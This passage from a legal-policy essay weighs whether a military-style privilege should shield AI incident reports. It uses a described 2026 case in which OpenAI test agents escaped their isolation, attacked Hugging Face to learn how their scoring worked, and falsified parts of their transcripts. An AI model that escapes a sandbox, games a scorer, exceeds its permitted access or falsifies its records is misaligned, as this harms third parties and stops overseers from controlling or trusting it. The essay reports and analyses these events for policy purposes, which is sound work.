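Accounts of the resulting recommendation disagree about who would benefit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the summary, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, to help companies affected by AI-driven attacks. But *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les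 modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology news site LeMagIT, describes leniency toward AI companies whose models carry out attacks. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software vendor Emergent, also identifies AI companies as the beneficiaries, though it dates the Thursday meeting to November 14, a Saturday.

The think tank's version fits better with the Reuters report, which relied on an administration spokesperson and linked legal relief to infrastructure operators. It matters a great deal who gets the relief. Relief for a hospital that reports an attack resembles the FAA's waiver for a pilot who reports an inadvertent mistake, while relief for the company whose model attacked the hospital would be more like relief for the manufacturer of a defective propeller.

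A later report suggests a broader measure. 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean news article, relays a Bloomberg report of December 7 about a planned presidential memorandum. The memorandum would direct agencies to review their policies to limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents to repair or prevent damage, including incidents that no current law requires them to disclose. In this account, the 12 months are the agencies' deadline for acting, whereas the think tank describes them as the minimum period of leniency. An official said companies would remain responsible for dealing with an incident and preventing another.

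Neither measure would by itself stop a private or state lawsuit. A federal agency can decline to bring its own enforcement action, and the president can direct agencies to consider declining. But without authority from Congress, neither can cancel an injured person's claim under state law or forbid a state attorney general to sue. A promise of leniency also would not make a company's report privileged, so a developer might still have to give its report to a plaintiff.

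### Two stronger models in cybersecurity law

Congress has given stronger protection to information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical details of threats with one another and with the federal government. It exempts the shared information from public-records laws and restricts how regulators can use it. It also protects companies from lawsuits over the act of sharing, but not from lawsuits over the weak security that let an attacker in. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the law expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

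A second statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, comes closer to a military-style privilege. It keeps a company's incident report to CISA out of discovery and evidence, along with drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report. Litigants can still obtain records that the company made for other reasons, such as system logs. They can also sue over the attack itself, but not over the company's act of reporting it.

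As in *Machin*, the underlying evidence stays available. But protection under the 2022 act depends on why someone created a document, while the military privilege depends largely on whether an investigator promised confidentiality. The act also makes no exception for a litigant with an unusually strong need. It concerns cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a chatbot that gave someone dangerous medical advice. Still, it shows that Congress can create a discovery privilege for reports from private companies without waiting for courts to extend the military privilege.

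### Proposals for AI reports

None of the main proposals for AI incident reporting appears to rely on *Machin*. They draw more on reporting systems in civil aviation and other industries, and they differ in what they would protect.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal by Noam Kolt and colleagues, recommends that developers report safety-critical information to government, other developers and independent experts, and considers liability safe harbors as an incentive. A safe harbor need not keep the report secret, so it can leave more evidence available than a privilege does. But it may leave an injured person worse off, because a safe harbor that covers private lawsuits can remove the claim altogether, while a privilege only makes the claim harder to prove.

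Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), set out the choices that any reporting system must make. Their framework has seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- the types of incident
- whether harm must have occurred
- how authorities enforce reporting
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report.

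They also studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The framework guides the design of a reporting system but does not prescribe a particular form of protection. Its anonymity dimension concerns the reporter's identity, so a system could protect the engineer who reports a failure and still leave the developer open to penalties and lawsuits.

Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating incident reporting from liability. The armed forces do something similar by running separate safety and legal investigations of the same accident. Separation does not require immunity, because a developer could still have to pay damages based on its logs and its employees' testimony while its safety report stayed out of the case. This would work only if the plaintiff had another way to get the facts. In the military system, the legal investigation supplies many of them.

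In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. The two activities create different legal risks. Developers that exchange warnings about a new attack may worry about antitrust law or about exposing trade secrets, and the 2015 act addresses some of these worries for cyber threats. A developer that tells a regulator about its own failure is more likely to worry about fines and lawsuits. Protecting exchanges between companies would not necessarily reduce those risks, and the public might learn nothing from the exchanges.

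GovAI's brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports, and that they place heavier duties on developers. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and share the lessons. A safe harbor in such a system would reward prompt and frank reporting of events that developers already had to disclose, much as Denmark's aviation law combined a duty to report with protection from punishment.

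A pilot is a sensible way to start because there is little evidence on whether legal protection makes AI developers more candid. Its effect would depend on which consequences it removed. Relief from regulatory fines would leave private plaintiffs' claims intact, so it might do little for a company that mainly fears a large damages award. The other recommendations, which would require developers to preserve data and admit independent investigators, would also leave developers with more evidence to hand over in discovery. Their lawyers would still have reason to keep written reports as short as the law allowed, unless a legislature also decided which of those records litigants may obtain.

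## Would a privilege like the military one work for AI developers?

The case for giving AI developers a privilege rests on a problem that the Air Force described in *Machin*. Details that help prevent another failure can also help someone sue over the one that already happened. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. In their October 2026 guidance, federal agencies ask developers to write down much of it, including root-cause analyses and after-action reports.

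### Lawyers already reshape cybersecurity investigations

No comparable study of AI developers exists, but there is evidence from cybersecurity that the prospect of litigation changes how companies investigate. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often run the whole response to a breach, partly to keep its records out of later lawsuits. Lawyers frequently told forensic firms not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could learn the findings, and refused to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police. Law firms increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

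These companies already had a privilege available, and much of the damage came from what their lawyers did to qualify for it. Attorney-client privilege covers an outside investigator's work only if it helps a lawyer give legal advice. According to JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info*, the court in litigation over a breach at the retailer Target considered whether the company would have investigated anyway, as in the Capital One case. Given rulings like this, a law firm advises in an article on JD Supra that companies significantly improve their odds of keeping an investigation privileged by structuring it correctly "from the outset". An investigation structured to satisfy a judge may be less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem.

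The interviews cannot show how often this happens, or whether the companies suffered more breaches as a result. Fear of lawsuits is only part of the explanation. The same habits spread to ransomware attacks, where litigation was less common, and Schwarcz and colleagues note that an emphasis on confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge. Still, the study supports a privilege that does not depend on legal advice, because it would remove one reason for lawyers to control the engineering work.

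### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The company intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

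The days before the attack show why candor could matter. On July 4, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests while it dealt with a vulnerability, then approved a restart on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. An engineer who took part in the restart decision could explain what the staff knew and why they thought it was safe to continue. Other developers could learn from that explanation, but a plaintiff could also use it to argue that OpenAI had been careless.

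At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI twice asked them back to examine more data. But it could redact non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. GovAI thinks voluntary investigations like this one produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

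METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its staff worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. This worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The Air Force had worried about witnesses holding back, but here the investigators had a reason to be careful too. A privilege for witness statements would not remove that reason, because METR would still depend on developers for access, but a law requiring independent investigations might.

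California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. It also cites OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The state wants civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders changing OpenAI's practices.

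*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson cited the technical and independent reports published since the incident as evidence of openness. A court has not yet decided which account is right.

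### How far the analogy holds

The government holds the military privilege, and the *Machin* court gave weight to the government's not being a party to the suit. A developer with the same privilege would usually be the defendant. It would also employ the witnesses and own most of the evidence, and it could publish favorable reports while withholding the rest. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the privilege to an independent investigator, so that the developer could neither invoke nor waive it alone.

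AI incidents also have no equivalent of the military's separate legal investigation. The closest thing in the Hugging Face case is the California Attorney General's use of subpoenas. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry. Even if such an inquiry succeeded, it would build the state's case, and private victims would not automatically see the file.

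Access to physical evidence also differs. In *Lofgren*, the manufacturer lost partly because it could examine the vehicle and the site itself. In the Hugging Face case, the closest equivalent to the vehicle is the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and METR could not run it. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough independent investigation requires being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A plaintiff would probably have to fight for each of these in court.

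The Air Force's argument that it could not compel testimony is weaker where a law already requires a report and an attorney general can issue subpoenas. But the reporting laws cover few events. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so developers can still choose much of what they disclose. They also report that the EU's AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI notified it about the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear whether the AI Act required that notification. Other companies might conclude that volunteering information is risky, although the AI Office's objection was that OpenAI had disclosed too little.

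A witness may have different fears from the company. A pilot who speaks to a safety board may fear military discipline. An engineer is unlikely to have to pay damages awarded against their employer, and may worry more about losing their job or being blamed by colleagues. Withholding the engineer's statement from plaintiffs would do little to ease those worries if managers could read it. A privilege for AI developers would probably have to withhold interview statements from the developer's management too, which is hard if the developer runs the investigation.

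### An illustration: sorting the Hugging Face evidence

No law gives an independent investigator the Air Force's privilege, and no court has applied *Machin* to these events. The table shows how the 1963 rule would probably sort the evidence if such a law existed and the investigator had promised confidentiality to some OpenAI employees.

| Material | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System logs and transcripts of the agents' work | Open to litigants | They existed before any promise and contain no confidential testimony |
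| Existing emails about the July 7 restart | Open to litigants | Employees wrote them in the course of their work, before the investigation |
| An engineer's confidential interview about the restart | Protected | The privilege exists mainly for statements like this |
| Technical findings about what the agents did | Mostly open | They resemble the mechanics' reports, except where they draw on confidential interviews |
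| Investigators' conclusions about why safeguards failed | Mixed | Those based on interviews, and policy recommendations, are protected, while conclusions based only on logs are open |

The transcripts include the agents' written reasoning, some of which reads like a confession. But the argument from candor does not apply to a model's records, because investigators do not have to reassure a model as they would a human witness.

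Most of the disputes would be about the last two rows. METR worked mainly from logs and transcripts, but its conversations with OpenAI researchers helped it understand how the company had assembled the data. If those conversations had been confidential, a judge would have had to decide which findings depended on them. The Department of Defense's broader protection for opinions about causes would avoid some of these decisions, but in a suit against a developer it could hide the most useful part of the investigation.

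Under the narrower rule, California would keep most of its evidence. It could seek the logs and the emails about the restart, and its lawyers could question the engineers under oath. It could still use the figure of more than 80 incidents, because OpenAI gave that figure to the attorney general, whose inquiry is a legal investigation. California would lose the engineers' confidential interviews and any conclusions that relied on them.

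OpenAI would benefit because its employees could discuss the restart with safety investigators without creating a transcript that the state could quote. But if the privilege came with a rule like the military's ban on using privileged information to determine liability, OpenAI also could not cite a protected investigation in court as proof that it had behaved responsibly.

Unlike California, Hugging Face and its customers cannot issue investigative subpoenas before suing, so a factual report that the developer had to disclose might help them more than it helped the state.

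### Why it would probably take a statute

A developer could ask a federal court to protect its internal reviews under the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some judges have recognized for candid self-evaluation. The privilege dates to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington, D.C., kept the minutes of hospital staff reviews from a malpractice plaintiff. Courts have not made it a dependable rule. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ordered a cruise line to give an injured seaman the minutes of its safety committee meetings. The judges doubted that companies would stop routine safety reviews because they might have to disclose them in lawsuits, since the reviews help prevent accidents and further lawsuits. The meetings took place before the accident,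 so the ruling did not settle whether the privilege could cover an inquiry held afterward. In 2000, the same court stated that it had not recognized the privilege.

The Supreme Court was also skeptical of a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university wanted to withhold confidential reviews of professors from an agency investigating discrimination, and warned that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The Court unanimously refused to create a privilege, partly because Congress had not provided one when it extended the discrimination law to universities. An AI developer asking a court for a privilege would face the same difficulty, because legislatures have written several AI reporting laws without a discovery privilege.

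Sending the report to a federal agency would not solve the problem. In *Weber*, the Supreme Court applied FOIA Exemption 5 to statements by the Air Force's own personnel. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), it refused to extend the exemption to documents that Native American tribes had sent the government while competing with others for water. The tribes were representing their own interests, as a developer would be when explaining its failure to a regulator.

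FOIA Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, is a better fit. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold safety reports that a nuclear industry group had given it voluntarily and in confidence. But the exemption would not stop a litigant from seeking such reports in discovery.

Congress has created a discovery privilege for safety reviews in medicine. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and other health care providers can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations. The analyses and related reports are privileged in most civil, criminal and administrative proceedings and exempt from FOIA. A judge can release material in a criminal case after reviewing it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that the evidence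 is not reasonably available elsewhere. The act also bars employers from punishing someone for reporting in good faith.

The privilege does not cover original medical records, billing and discharge information, or anything the provider keeps separately from the safety system. Sending a copy of a patient's chart to a safety organization does not make the original privileged. An equivalent rule for AI would protect analysis written for safety purposes but leave logs, test results and existing messages available.

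In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act did not protect incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep. If Congress copied that act for AI, the privilege might not cover a report that California already requires, but could cover an additional voluntary analysis. That division would be sensible, but developers and regulators would need to know in advance which documents were privileged.

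Patients also start with more information than most victims of an AI incident. They can usually obtain their own medical records, and another doctor can often use them to explain what went wrong. Someone whose data an AI agent copied may have no records showing how the agent escaped.

### The cost to deterrence and to victims

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, and a privilege weakens that reason if it makes carelessness harder to prove. This matters especially for AI agents that act without instructions. The main federal anti-hacking statute requires intentional access, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others. A victim might instead claim negligence, but would need evidence of what the company knew and which precautions it took, and the clearest evidence might be in a protected interview.

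OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal AI legislation would preserve accountability for severe harms and reject "blanket safe harbors". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this a stance rather than a standard. A working law would have to define how careful developers must be, who may sue, and whether following the rules excuses a developer or is only evidence of care. Khan argues that audits and disclosures can detect a failure but do not bind a company unless the law defines the consequences. The analysis is about liability rather than privilege, and Khan accepts that incident reporting needs some form of confidentiality. But a privilege could also allow failures to be detected without consequences for the company if it left victims with a right to sue but no practical way to prove their case.

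A narrower privilege would protect what people tell safety investigators but not the underlying facts. Schwarcz and colleagues recommend a similar exchange for cybersecurity, in which companies could keep their response to an attack confidential but would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. An AI law could likewise require the developer to preserve and hand over the logs and the records of important decisions, along with a timeline and a description of the safeguards in use. Victims would then have a substitute for the military's legal investigation, and a developer could not hide an existing email by attaching it to an interview.

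The cost of understanding the facts would remain a problem. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the Hugging Face data. The transcripts were so long that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that METR sometimes did not notice for a while. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. Machin's lawyers could show photographs of the propeller to an engineer, but an injured person who received the METR files without the investigators' analysis might be unable to use them.

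Someone would also have to separate the statements from the facts. Khan suggests that developers file unredacted versions of their public transparency reports with a regulator in confidence, and that someone be appointed to settle disputes over redactions. A similar arrangement could work for incident reports, with a judge reviewing contested passages in camera. But few judges could tell without expert help whether a technical finding came from a log or from an engineer's explanation of it.

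The narrower rule might not make companies themselves much more forthcoming. If the logs and emails already contain evidence of carelessness, protecting an interview does not remove the company's main legal risk. Its lawyers could still advise against inviting investigators in, or insist that the investigation exclude the safeguards.
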